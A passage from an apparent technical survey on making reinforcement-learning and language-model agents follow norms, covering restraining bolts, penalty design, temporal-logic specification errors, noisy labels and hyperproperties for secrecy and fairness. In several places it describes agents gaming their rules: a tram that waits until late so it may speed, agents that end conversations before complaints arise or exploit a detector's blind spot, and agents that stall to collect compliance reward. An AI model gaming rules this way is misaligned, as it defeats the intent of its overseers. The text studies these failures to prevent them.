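If the designer instead accepts every trace on which the agent reports each mistake, the formula becomes G(early → X reported), which no longer includes the identification rule. The agent may open any order early as long as it reports doing so. Neufeld and colleagues proved in 2022 that both losses occur in general if the other norms don't interact with these two.

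For some norms the weaker formula is acceptable. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days or, failing that, pay 5 per cent more within 15 days. A business may be content with either. The weaker formula is not acceptable for the standard "gentle murder" example, because a gentle murderer still hasn't done what he should. In that example, you ought not to kill, but if you do, you ought to do it gently.

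Neufeld and colleagues showed the effect in a small game. A merchant crosses a map, collects wood from trees and ore from rocks, and sells them at a market. In some areas bandits attack, and the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to flee, though fleeing always fails. Two norms require a "pacifist" merchant to stay out of dangerous areas and, if bandits attack, to hand over its goods. The only way out of its home region leads through a dangerous area, and farther on the merchant can choose between a second dangerous area and a safe route.

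The merchant is meant to cross the first of two dangerous areas, give up the goods there, and avoid the second. It could never leave home with one formula for both norms, and its best route with the weaker formula led through both areas.

### Restraining bolts

To get this behaviour, a designer can give each norm its own reward or penalty. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) introduced this technique, which is named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A restraining bolt consists of a labelling function and a list of formulas, each with a reward that is added to the agent's own. The formulas are like those that compile into reward machines.

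The new idea was to separate the agent from the bolt. The bolt can use facts that the agent can't observe, and its designer needs to know only the rough size of the agent's own rewards. The agent conforms to the formulas only as far as the rewards make it worthwhile, so a restraining bolt doesn't guarantee compliance.

The obvious way to use a bolt for norms is to reward compliance. As with the reward for keeping the identification rule, an agent can then earn more by putting off its task. In their 2024 work, Neufeld and colleagues calculated what this does to the merchant on a smaller map with one dangerous area, one tree and one rock. Collecting a resource earns 50 and selling one earns 100. The norm forbids cutting wood, G(at_tree → ¬extract), and the merchant earns r for each step on which it complies. It starts in the dangerous area and has three main options:

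| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Collect and sell only ore | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Collect and sell ore and wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Keep trying to flee from the bandits | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

In the last case the game ends after 15 failed attempts, with a penalty of 50. The merchant should choose the first policy. For this to beat cutting wood, the reward must satisfy

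r > 50 + 100γ⁶,

which is 103.14 for γ = 0.9. To beat staying with the bandits, which collects r for five more steps, it must also satisfy

r < (50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵) / (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴),

which is 59.99. No reward is both above 103.14 and below 59.99. A different γ might help, but the developer may already have chosen γ to suit the merchant's main task.

The calculation assumes that the merchant loses r only on the step when it cuts the wood. Strictly, the formula stays false from then on, so the merchant would lose r on every remaining step. The first threshold would then drop to about 22.01, and any reward between 22.01 and 59.99 would work. But a merchant that had cut one tree would lose nothing more by cutting others. To discourage repeated violations, the bolt has to resume the reward after each one, and then the two conditions contradict each other.

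### Penalising violations instead

Neufeld and colleagues' solution, the normative restraining bolt, pairs violation specifications with penalties. If the merchant pays r for cutting wood and gets nothing for complying, the values for γ = 0.9 are:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Collect and sell only ore | 75.37 |
| Collect and sell ore and wood | 143.04 − 0.656r |
| Keep trying to flee from the bandits | −10.29 |

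The penalty still has to exceed 103.14, but there is no longer an upper limit, because staying with the bandits earns nothing. An agent may also avoid work without a penalty by making sure that the norm never applies to it.

A violation specification such as F(at_tree ∧ extract) stays true once the merchant has cut a tree, so a plain automaton would keep fining the merchant. The program therefore resets the automaton after each fine. The automaton returns to the start state for immediate and achievement obligations, but to the state just before the violation for maintenance obligations, because those are still in force.

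The pacifist merchant gets a penalty of 5 for being in a dangerous area and a further 120 for not handing over its goods when attacked. This restores the distinctions that a single formula loses:

| What the merchant does | One formula for both norms | Weaker formula | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the dangerous area | True | True | 0 |
| Enters and hands over its goods | False | True | −5 |
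| Enters and fights | False | False | −125 |

After training, the merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area, which it couldn't avoid, and stayed out of the second. Without the reset, it would have gone through the second area too, since it would have been penalized either way.

For exceptions, the designer adds a reward that cancels the penalty. In another test, the merchant received a penalty of 100 for cutting wood, along with a reward of 100 if it had no wood yet, and it cut exactly one tree. In a third test, a penalty of 50 for not being at the market at sunset led it to take a shorter and less profitable route. Neufeld and colleagues found all these amounts by trial and error.

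### Ranked norms and computed penalties

Setting penalties by trial and error is harder when norms conflict, because the size of one penalty affects whether another works. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan let a program compute the penalties, and the designer only ranks the norms. The ranking is strict, so the program first looks for the policies with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then narrows those to the ones with the fewest expected violations of the next norm, and so on, considering the merchant's profit last.

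MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which each policy has several values at once. Here, these are its expected discounted violations of each norm and its expected profit. The program works in three steps:

1. It computes every combination of values that is the best for some choice of penalties.
2. It picks the combination that comes first in the designer's ranking.
3. It finds the smallest penalties under which this combination beats all the others, using linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear conditions.

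Neufeld and colleagues proved that an agent trained with these penalties follows the ranking. The proof concerns discounted violations, so later violations count for less, as with discounted costs in a constrained MDP.

They tested a conflict in which the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and also stay out of dangerous areas, with the deadline ranked higher. With only the danger norm, the merchant circled near its home until the game timed out. With both norms, it crossed the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and stayed out of the other. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering danger. The more important norm had the smaller penalty because a penalty only has to outweigh what the agent would gain by violating the norm, and the merchant already has a reason to go to the market. For the pacifist merchant, the program computed that penalties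 of 2.9 and 67.7 were enough, where the earlier work had used 5 and 120.

The agent also learns separate value estimates for each norm, so a developer can switch a norm off without retraining it. In one test, permission to cut a single tree took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, cut the second and left the rest alone.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Finding the penalties for two norms in this small game took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

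### When a strict ranking is too strict

A strict ranking can also be a bad idea in itself. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. If there is always some risk of a collision on the road and none in the garage, a car that follows a strict ranking will stay in the garage and ignore its passenger, however small the risk on the road.

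They therefore let a large improvement on one norm make up for a slight deterioration on a more important one. They score a policy by

(average return / highest possible return) + Σ bʷ · (1 − average violations / most possible violations),

where the sum runs over the norms, w is a norm's rank (higher for more important norms) and b is a number that the designer chooses. Suppose avoiding collisions has rank 2, following the passenger's instructions has rank 1, and b = 10. A car that drives and has a collision on one trip in 10,000 gets 100 × 0.9999 + 10 = 109.99 from the two norms. A car that stays in the garage gets 100. The garage would win only if b were above about 10,000.

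Someone still has to choose b, which sets how much a collision counts relative to disobedience. With a limit on the expected number of collisions, they would instead state directly how many are tolerable.

Computing all the best combinations was infeasible for larger problems, so Neufeld and colleagues searched for good penalties by sampling. For each set of norms, they tried 100 choices of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five agents with each, and kept the choice with the best score for b = 10.

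### Pac-Man with norms

They tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man, using a small maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. Pac-Man earns 10 points per pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point per step. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends and Pac-Man loses 500 points. After eating one of two power pellets, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for a while, earning 200 points for each. The highest possible score is 1,795.

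The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. The "hungry" norm is an achievement obligation to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. When both are in force, "hungry" has priority, so the ideal agent eats exactly one ghost.

The researchers used two standard learning algorithms. DQN trains a neural network to estimate the return from each action, while PPO adjusts the policy directly. The table gives averages per game over 20 trained agents, each of which played 10,000 games:

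| Norms in force | Algorithm | "Vegan" violations | "Hungry" violations | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry | DQN | | 0.12 | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | | 0.06 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Both | DQN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18% | 44 |
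| Both | PPO | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% | 909 |

A single prohibition worked very well. With DQN, violations of the "vegan" norm, which forbids eating ghosts, fell from 3.71 per game to under 0.01. The score also fell, from 1,490 to 869, but 3.71 ghosts are worth about 740 points, so the loss comes from the norm and not from worse play. The agent won more games than before.

When the norms conflicted, the result depended on the algorithm. PPO came close to the ideal, eating about one ghost per game. DQN broke the more important norm in 41% of games and won only 18%. With an added contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for one step after eating a ghost, DQN won 77% of games and broke the "hungry" norm in only 12%. The other two norms still conflicted as before, so the conflict alone doesn't explain DQN's earlier results. PPO broke the new obligation about three times in 1,000 games.

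Permissions produced a different kind of error, in which an agent avoided something it was allowed to do. When Pac-Man was allowed to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, DQN ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, about as many as without any norms. PPO ate only 0.73, less than half of its earlier 1.82. The researchers think it had difficulty telling the two ghosts apart. A count of violations doesn't show this error, because leaving a permission unused isn't a violation.

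Two other recent methods for the same game averaged 0.06 and 0.19 "vegan" violations, compared with under 0.01 for restraining bolts. Restraining bolts used more training data but, unlike the other two methods, did not need a model of the game.

The agents in all these tests received a prepared list of features, such as the positions of the ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game. These agents obeyed the "vegan" norm just as well as before and the "hungry" norm about as well, but won fewer games. Training on images produced no good policy for any set of norms that combined "hungry" with "vegan". The penalty for eating a ghost comes immediately, while the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100, long after the agent missed its chance to do so.

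## Where the written rule and the intended rule come apart

An agent can satisfy a formula on every run and still break the rule that the formula's author had in mind. Suppose the shop may pass a customer's details to another company only if she has agreed. With the labels *shared* and *consented*, the rule in pure-past LTL is

H(shared → O consented).

Before a program can check whether a run complies, somebody has to write this formula, and a labelling function has to detect sharing and consent. Mistakes in either can make a breach look like compliance. Even if both are right, an agent may find a way to make the rule stop applying.

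### Writing and reading formulas

Two small slips change what the formula permits:

| Formula | {consented}, {shared} | {shared}, { } | { }, { } |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(shared → O consented) | True | False | True |
| shared → O consented | True | True | True |
| ¬shared U consented | True | False | False |

Without H, the formula checks only the last step, so the agent may share the details as long as it does something else afterwards. The formula with U rejects a conversation in which nobody shares anything. All three formulas accept the ordinary compliant run in the second column, so a test on that run alone would miss both mistakes.

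People often make such mistakes. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students on a logic course and researchers with LTL experience to translate short English sentences into formulas and formulas into English. Students got 47% of the translations into LTL wrong, and researchers got 28% wrong. For translations into English, the figures were 23% and 15%. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". When reading formulas, half of one group of students and nine of the 11 in another confused "until" with "weak until". The questions had caused trouble in an earlier round, so the error rates are probably higher than for typical formulas.

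Some wrong answers came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on at some point, or that it changes from off to on. A formula has to express one of these meanings, and whoever writes it may not notice that there was a choice.

Approving a rule is harder than translating it, because the reader has to consider every run that the rule allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people rules in signal temporal logic for a team's movements in capture the flag, and asked whether every plan that followed the rules would win. Participants could answer that the rules guarantee a win, that no plan can follow them, or that some permitted plan loses. They were right 45% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. Replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference.

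The participants usually recognised rules that worked but mostly missed the ones that allowed a loss. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A reviewer with the same habits would tend to approve a rule with a gap.

Given two candidate formulas, a program can translate both into automata and search for the shortest trace on which they disagree. For the first two rows of the table, that trace is {shared}, { }. The rule's author then only has to say whether the agent may share a customer's details without her consent and do something else afterwards. Greenman and colleagues found that people made far fewer mistakes when judging single traces than when writing formulas. They suggest using example runs, as do Siu and colleagues, but neither study measured how much the examples help.

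A developer can make the same comparison when a language model writes the formula, by requesting several translations of the same sentence and looking at the traces on which they disagree. A mistake shared by every translation won't show up as a disagreement, so the developer still needs some traces with known verdicts.

### What a privacy law requires

Laws need more than LTL. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, translated parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, into metric first-order temporal logic. This logic extends LTL with data values and time limits. One of their examples, in the notation used here, is

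G ∀app, data, user, purpose [uses(app, data, user, purpose) → O consent(user, app, purpose)].

The intended rule is that an app may use a person's data for a given purpose only if that person has consented to that app and that purpose. The label *consented* can't express this, because it doesn't record who consented or to what. Plain LTL would need a separate label for each combination of person, app and purpose. With 1,000 customers, ten apps and ten purposes, that is 100,000 labels for consent alone, and each new customer would add another 100.

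The example also does not handle withdrawal of consent, which the GDPR allows, because O consent stays true forever once consent is given. For a single customer and purpose, the condition should be ¬withdrawn S consented, meaning that she has consented and has not withdrawn it since.

Deadlines are easy to encode if the law gives a number. Article 12 normally gives a company one month to act on a person's request about her data, and a time limit on F can express that. But the article also requires action "without undue delay", and no temporal operator determines which delays are undue. Somebody has to choose a number of days or leave each case to a human judge. Article 7(1) is also difficult to encode, because it requires a company that relies on consent to "be able to demonstrate" that the person gave it. A log records what the company did, so a program needs a further test to decide what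 the company could prove.

Hublet and colleagues found a serious mistake in an earlier formalisation of Article 7(1). The formalisation, which lawyers had reviewed, belongs to DAPRECO, a collection of 966 formulas about the GDPR. Written in temporal logic, the duty to demonstrate consent arose only if the customer consented at the same moment as the company processed her data. If she ticked a box on Monday and the company used her data on Tuesday, the duty never arose, and a company with no record of her consent would comply. Adding O before the consent condition fixes this.

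A study of the DAPRECO formulas for seven articles found many further problems, such as undefined terms and wrong timing. No legal experts took part in the study, so lawyers would have to review the corrected formulas too.

### Rules that never come into play

The DAPRECO formula was satisfied vacuously, because a conditional rule holds if its condition never arises. The rule's author usually wants this, since an agent that shares no data has kept the rule about sharing. But a perfect compliance score may then mean that the rule was never tested, for example because somebody renamed the data-sharing tool and the labelling function no longer recognises it.

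A vacuity check replaces the part of the formula that states the requirement with something false. For the rule about sharing this gives

H(shared → false),

which is equivalent to H ¬shared. If a run satisfies this stricter formula as well, it passed only because the agent shared nothing. If every run in a test set does, the tests contain no information about whether the agent asks for consent. Applied to logs in which consent always came before processing, the same check would have exposed the mistake in the DAPRECO formula.

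The check also gives a more informative compliance rate. Suppose an agent shares data in 20 of 1,000 conversations and lacks consent in ten of those 20. It complies in 99% of all conversations, but in only half of those where it shared data.

The check cannot determine why a condition is rare. The labels may be broken, customers may seldom raise the matter, or the agent may be avoiding it. For example, an agent that must answer every complaint can follow the rule by ending conversations before anyone complains.

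### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Customers often express consent in ordinary prose, so a trained detector may have to recognise it. How far one can trust a detection depends on how common the event is. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a robot on a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Its sensor is right 99% of the time, both in cells with a machine and in cells without one. If the sensor reports a machine, the probability that there is one is

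(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

About a third of the reports are false, because there are so many more cells without a machine.

Small detection errors accumulate over a long conversation. Suppose the shop's detector mistakes 1% of ordinary messages for consent, and its errors are independent. Over 50 such messages, the probability of at least one false consent is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A single error lifts the restriction for the rest of the conversation. Keeping the probability below 1% would require an error rate of no more than about 0.02%. A rule that requires new consent for every disclosure limits the damage, since each false label can permit only one disclosure.

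False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. Suppose the detector wrongly reports *shared* for 0.1% of messages, and each conversation has 100 messages and no consent. The detector then flags about 9.5% of the conversations that contain no breach. If 1% of all conversations contain a real breach and the detector catches every one, only about a tenth of the flagged conversations contain a real breach. Most penalties based on these labels would therefore punish an agent for a breach that didn't happen.

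One response is to keep a probability for each state of the reward machine instead of picking one state. Parac and colleagues gave these probabilities to the agent, and their program also learned the machine from noisy traces. They tested six tasks in two simulated environments, with noise mainly on the sensor for the first event each task required. Even when only 80% of the detections could be trusted, the agents did about as well as agents with a correct hand-written machine, except on the hardest grid task. An earlier learning method that treated every label as correct did much worse with noise.

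With sensors that were 80% accurate, the agents could learn to visit up to three places in order. Their performance began to fall at four places and collapsed at five. If each detection is correct with probability 0.8, five in a row are all correct only about a third of the time.

In a coffee-delivery task where all the relevant sensors were noisy, agents with the correct hand-written reward machine did worse than agents with a learned one. At each step, there was a small chance that false readings had moved the machine to "task complete". These chances added up until the program ended the run too early, but they added up more slowly in the learned machine.

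An agent that treats each reading as new evidence can become overconfident, because repeated readings often share the same error. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot estimates a 30% chance that one cell contains gold. If it digs there twice and treats the results as independent, its estimate of having found gold rises to 1 − 0.7² = 51%, although the second dig adds no information. After k digs the estimate is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. Robots trained with this method repeatedly dug in the same cell. Similarly, a cleaning agent often stayed in the entrance hall while its estimate that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

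Another agent had to obey a traffic light, and its software treated the detector's best guess as certain. The agent often reversed through the junction on red because its forward-facing camera could not see the light. The rewards in training came from the true labels, so the detector's blind spot earned the agent no extra reward and only gave it a wrong estimate of whether it had broken the rule. If the reward had also come from the detector, the agent could have reversed through red lights without penalty.

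Li and colleagues got better results from a network that reads the whole history and predicts the state of the reward machine directly, so that it can learn which readings belong together. In all four of their environments, agents with such a predictor did nearly as well as agents with perfect labels. In three of them, the predictor was a neural network trained on 2,000 episodes labelled with the correct machine states. It works only for the machine it was trained on. With rules of conduct, breaches may be too rare in the training data for the network to learn to recognise them.

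A developer can also require several detectors to agree that the customer has consented. If two detectors each mistake 1% of messages for consent and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.01% of messages, and the probability of a false consent in 50 messages falls from 39% to 0.5%. But if half of the messages that fool one detector also fool the other, the probability is still about 22%. Two language models trained on similar text may well misclassify the same phrases. Requiring agreement also means missing more real consent. If each detector independently misses 5% of cases, the pair misses nearly 10%. A button that the customer presses herself avoids most of these problems, because the program no longer has to interpret what she wrote.

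### Bringing about the exception

An agent can get round a rule by causing an exception to it, even when the formula and labels are correct. Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. In one example, an automated tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram waits at a stop to collect more passengers, becomes late and then speeds legally. In the shop, an agent that may skip identification when a product is on fire could try to trigger that exception by asking every caller whether the product feels warm.

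Norm avoidance differs from lying about the facts. An accurate label for urgency stops an agent from inventing an excuse to book business class, but better labels make no difference in the tram example because the tram really is late.

In Alcaraz's terminology, an exception "defeats" a norm. An agent avoids a norm if it does what the defeated norm forbids and has neither of these excuses:

- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
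- The agent defeated the norm on a compliant route to another goal, and every compliant route to that goal would have defeated it.

The thesis's wording seems to require both excuses at once, but one of its test cases accepts an agent that has only the second.

To decide whether the agent is responsible for an exception, the program learns an estimate Q_D(s, a) for each norm. It is 0 if the norm stays in force after action a in state s, and −1 if the norm will be defeated. The agent is responsible if it chooses a although some other action x has

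Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a).

The tram could have left on time, so it is responsible for being late.

Alcaraz tested three agents that rank their objectives strictly. All three first minimise violations of norms in force, then non-compliance with norms they themselves defeated. Lex then maximises its reward. Before maximising reward, Lex-C reaches as many goals as it can and prefers routes that comply even with defeated norms. Lex-O works like Lex-C but accepts the second excuse.

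| Situation | Intended behaviour | Agents that choose it |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's road, and there is no detour | Drive on the pavement | All three |
| An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a detour | Take the detour | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| A household may buy extra electricity only if it has used less than its optimal amount from a shared pool | Use the optimal amount and buy none | All three |
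| The household uses less because it shares with its neighbours | Share, then buy | Lex-O |
| A tram could wait until it is late, then speed | Leave on time | All three |
| A tram waits at a busy stop to serve more passengers | Wait, then shorten the next stop | All three |

An agent trained only to maximise its reward behaved as intended only in the first case. But it received no penalty for breaking norms, and in three of its five failures it broke a norm that was in force. Only the other two, the detour and the tram that waits so it can speed, show it exploiting an exception.

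The cases are also small, each with a handful of states, one norm and no randomness, and the designer has to specify which states count as goals. The cases show that the rankings produce the intended choices in simple situations, but not how often agents avoid norms in practice. A language-model agent has no table of estimates for its possible actions, so the test of responsibility would need a different implementation.

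Deliberately changing whether a rule applies is often legitimate. The shop's agent looks up a customer to lift the ban on opening her order, which is what the rule is meant to make it do. This rule, H(opened → O identified), has almost the same logical form as the tram's rule, H(speeding → late), but the shop wants agents to look up every customer before opening an order, while the tram company doesn't want trams to wait until they are late. Designers therefore have to specify which conditions an agent may bring about on purpose. Alcaraz similarly concludes that an algorithm probably can't distinguish obligations from exceptions without more expert knowledge.

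Motives complicate the matter for people. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed to go outside. Alcaraz sees nothing wrong with this if the owner wanted a dog anyway, and points out that a law against adopting dogs for this reason would probably also stop people who simply love dogs. Similarly, a blanket ban on causing exceptions would stop the shop's agent from asking every caller about warm products, but also from asking a caller who mentions a smell of smoke.

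## Rules that compare several possible runs

A program can check every rule discussed so far by looking at one run at a time. Two common rules of conduct are different:

- What you tell one client must not depend on another client's secrets.
- Treat applicants alike if they differ only in a protected trait, such as religion.

Whether an agent follows these rules depends on what it would have done if the secret or the trait had been different, so checking this requires comparing several possible runs.

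The rule "Identify the customer before opening an order" is a trace property. A trace property is a set of traces, and an agent satisfies it if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and an agent satisfies it if the complete set of traces it can produce is one of those sets. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperty" in 2008, according to *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025).

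### Why no formula about one trace is enough

Suppose the shop supplies two competing businesses, run by Ann and Ben. Ann may have reserved most of the cameras in stock, in confidence. Ben asks whether he should order soon, and the agent either urges him to or doesn't. There are four possible traces:

| | Agent urges Ben to order | Agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has reserved cameras | {reserved}, {asked}, {urged} | {reserved}, {asked}, { } |
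| Ann has reserved nothing | { }, {asked}, {urged} | { }, {asked}, { } |

A random agent tosses a coin to decide what to tell Ben. It can produce all four traces, so Ben learns nothing about Ann. A leaky agent urges Ben exactly when Ann has reserved cameras. It produces only the top left and bottom right traces, so Ben can infer from the advice whether Ann has reserved cameras.

Suppose that some LTL formula φ is true on every trace of an agent exactly when the agent keeps Ann's secret. The random agent keeps it, so φ is true on all four traces. Both of the leaky agent's traces are among those four, so φ is true on them too. The leaky agent would then have to keep the secret, but it doesn't, so no such formula exists. The same argument applies to any test that checks each trace separately, including every automaton.

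Rewards don't solve the problem either. A third agent could do the opposite of the leaky one and urge Ben exactly when Ann has reserved nothing. Whatever reward each trace earns, the random agent's expected reward is the average of the two leaking agents' expected rewards, so at least one of them scores at least as high as the random agent. The same is true of the expected costs in a constrained MDP.

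### Formulas about several traces

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL in its present form. HyperLTL adds two quantifiers to LTL. ∀t means "for every trace t that the system can produce", and ∃t means "for some trace t". The quantifiers come first, followed by an ordinary LTL formula in which each atomic proposition is labelled with its trace. For example, G(urged(t) ↔ urged(t′)) means that the agent urges Ben at exactly the same steps in t and t′.

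*A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) points out that putting ∀t in front of an LTL formula turns it into a HyperLTL formula. The identification rule becomes ∀t (¬opened(t) W identified(t)). This rule controls which orders the agent may open, but not what the agent does with the information afterwards.

The secrecy rule needs two traces:

∀t ∀t′ [G(asked(t) ↔ asked(t′)) → G(urged(t) ↔ urged(t′))].

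If Ben writes the same thing in two runs, the agent must give him the same advice in both. The rule has to hold whatever Ann has done, so it doesn't use the label *reserved*. The leaky agent's two traces violate this rule.

This common form has a weakness in conversations, where Ben's next message depends on the advice he got. If he always asks another question after being urged and otherwise leaves, his messages differ between the two runs, and the formula no longer compares them. A stricter version requires the advice to agree until the first step at which Ben's messages differ:

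∀t ∀t′ [(urged(t) ↔ urged(t′)) W ¬(asked(t) ↔ asked(t′))].

Both versions may be too strict for a working shop. If Ann reserves the last of the cameras, the agent has to tell Ben that they are out of stock. Clarkson and colleagues treat a similar case, a password checker that must reveal whether a password was right. They compare only runs in which the fact that may be revealed is the same. The shop could likewise compare only runs with the same stock status.

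Equal treatment has the same form, with the protected trait in the role of the secret. If the shop's agent decides on applications for credit, the rule might be

∀t ∀t′ [((income(t) ↔ income(t′)) ∧ (debts(t) ↔ debts(t′))) → G(approved(t) ↔ approved(t′))],

where *income* and *debts* describe the application at the first step. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which facts may make a difference. If postcodes are on the list, the agent may treat two postcodes differently, even if nearly everyone with the protected trait lives in one of them.

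### "For all pairs" and "there exists another"

The random agent also violates the secrecy formula, because it gives different advice in runs where Ben writes the same thing. (The proof above still works under this stricter standard, because an agent that always urges Ben complies, as does one that never urges him, and together they produce all four traces.) Rejecting randomness is a problem for language models, which normally choose their words partly at random.

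A weaker rule, called noninference, requires that for every trace there exists another in which Ann has reserved nothing and Ben sees the same:

∀t ∃t′ G[¬reserved(t′) ∧ (asked(t) ↔ asked(t′)) ∧ (urged(t) ↔ urged(t′))].

The random agent satisfies this formula. The leaky agent doesn't, because it never urges Ben when Ann has reserved nothing.

But noninference only prevents Ben from learning that Ann has reserved cameras, not from learning that she hasn't. Suppose an agent never urges Ben when Ann has reserved cameras, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to urge him. It satisfies the formula, yet if it urges Ben, he knows that Ann has reserved nothing. Generalized noninterference rules this out by requiring that, for any two traces, there is a third with Ann's part from the first and Ben's part from the second. The agent fails because none of its traces combines *reserved* with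 *urged*. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) describes a journal editor who would break the same rule by using secret information to enforce a quota of accepted articles.

Even generalized noninterference depends only on which traces are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose an agent urges Ben with probability 0.99 if Ann has reserved cameras and 0.01 if she hasn't. All four traces are possible, so the agent satisfies the property. But if Ann was equally likely to have reserved cameras or not, Ben can guess correctly 99% of the time whether she did. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) proposes a logic that can limit the probability of a correct guess or the difference between two probabilities.

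The choice of quantifier also affects shields, which can remove traces. Removing traces can't break a "for all pairs" rule, since fewer pairs remain to compare, but it can break a "there exists another" rule. For example, a shield that blocked two of the random agent's four traces could turn that agent into the leaky one.

### What checking and synthesis cost

To check a "for all pairs" formula, a program runs two copies of the system's model side by side and treats each pair of traces as a single trace. It can then use ordinary LTL methods. If the original model has 1,000 states, the combined model can have up to a million.

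Checking a formula takes far more computation when it mixes ∀ and ∃. Beutner and Finkbeiner give the complexity as k-fold exponential for a formula that switches k times between them. A method that needs less computation treats ∀t ∃t′ as a game, in which a refuter builds t one step at a time and a verifier responds by extending t′. If the verifier can always win, the formula holds. But the verifier may lose even when the formula holds, because it can't see how t will continue. For example, if the first step of t′ has to match the last step of t, a suitable t′ may always exist, but the verifier has to choose that first step before it sees how t ends.

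Constructing a system that satisfies a formula is harder still. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties*, note that no algorithm can solve the general problem once a formula has two universal quantifiers. They study an easier problem, controller synthesis, which starts from a finite model and only selects which controllable transitions to keep. An algorithm exists for this, but with "for all pairs" formulas the problem is NP-complete in the size of the model, so all known algorithms can take exponential time. A shield's safety game needs only polynomial time. Controller synthesis is harder because the runs depend on each other. For example, whether the agent may urge Ben when Ann has reserved cameras depends on what it does when she hasn't.

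One example is a mediator that handles a message and two receipts so that neither the sender nor the recipient can get proof of the exchange unless the other does too. The formula for this also allows a mediator that issues both receipts after the sender has delivered the message directly, even though the mediator cannot know about that delivery. Another hyperproperty excludes this by requiring the mediator to act the same in runs it cannot tell apart.

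Rules that only compare probabilities can take much less computation to check. To test for equal treatment, a designer could model two applicants as two start states of an MDP and check whether both get credit with the same probability. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms for many questions of this kind, although checking more general probabilistic hyperproperties of MDPs is undecidable. Once the policy is fixed, a program can compute each probability separately and compare them, without building a model of paired runs.

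### Testing with paired inputs

A language-model agent has too many states for these methods, so a developer has to rely on sampled runs. A single run isn't enough, because an agent that urges Ben after Ann has reserved cameras may be leaking her secret, or it may give everyone the same advice.

In a paired test, the tester runs the agent twice with the same messages from Ben and changes only what Ann has done. One pair with different advice proves a violation of a "for all pairs" rule, but matching pairs can't prove compliance while other inputs remain untested. For a "there exists another" rule, even a violation is hard to prove, because a later run might produce the missing trace.

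If the agent chooses its words partly at random, the tester has to compare frequencies. To estimate a probability to within ε, with at most a chance δ of a larger error, Hoeffding's inequality says that

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs are enough. Suppose the tester wants the difference between the two frequencies to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. The errors can add up, so each frequency needs ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.025, which takes 877 runs with Ann's reservation and 877 without. An accuracy of 0.01 would take about 88,000 runs of each.

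All these runs test only one secret and one message from Ben. To estimate the worst case over many inputs, Ahmadian and Torfah fit a curve to the largest values in a sample and extrapolate to the maximum. On a simulated password system, their estimates of an attacker's best chance of guessing a password were within 0.02 of the true values. The extrapolation assumes that extreme values follow a regular pattern. If only one unusual phrase makes an agent reveal a secret, the sample will probably contain no sign of it.

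Keeping the secret out of the agent's input is often easier. If the agent that talks to Ben has no access to Ann's data, either directly or through facts such as the stock level, its advice can't depend on that data. Hiding a protected trait is harder, since a name or a turn of phrase may reveal it.

### HypRL

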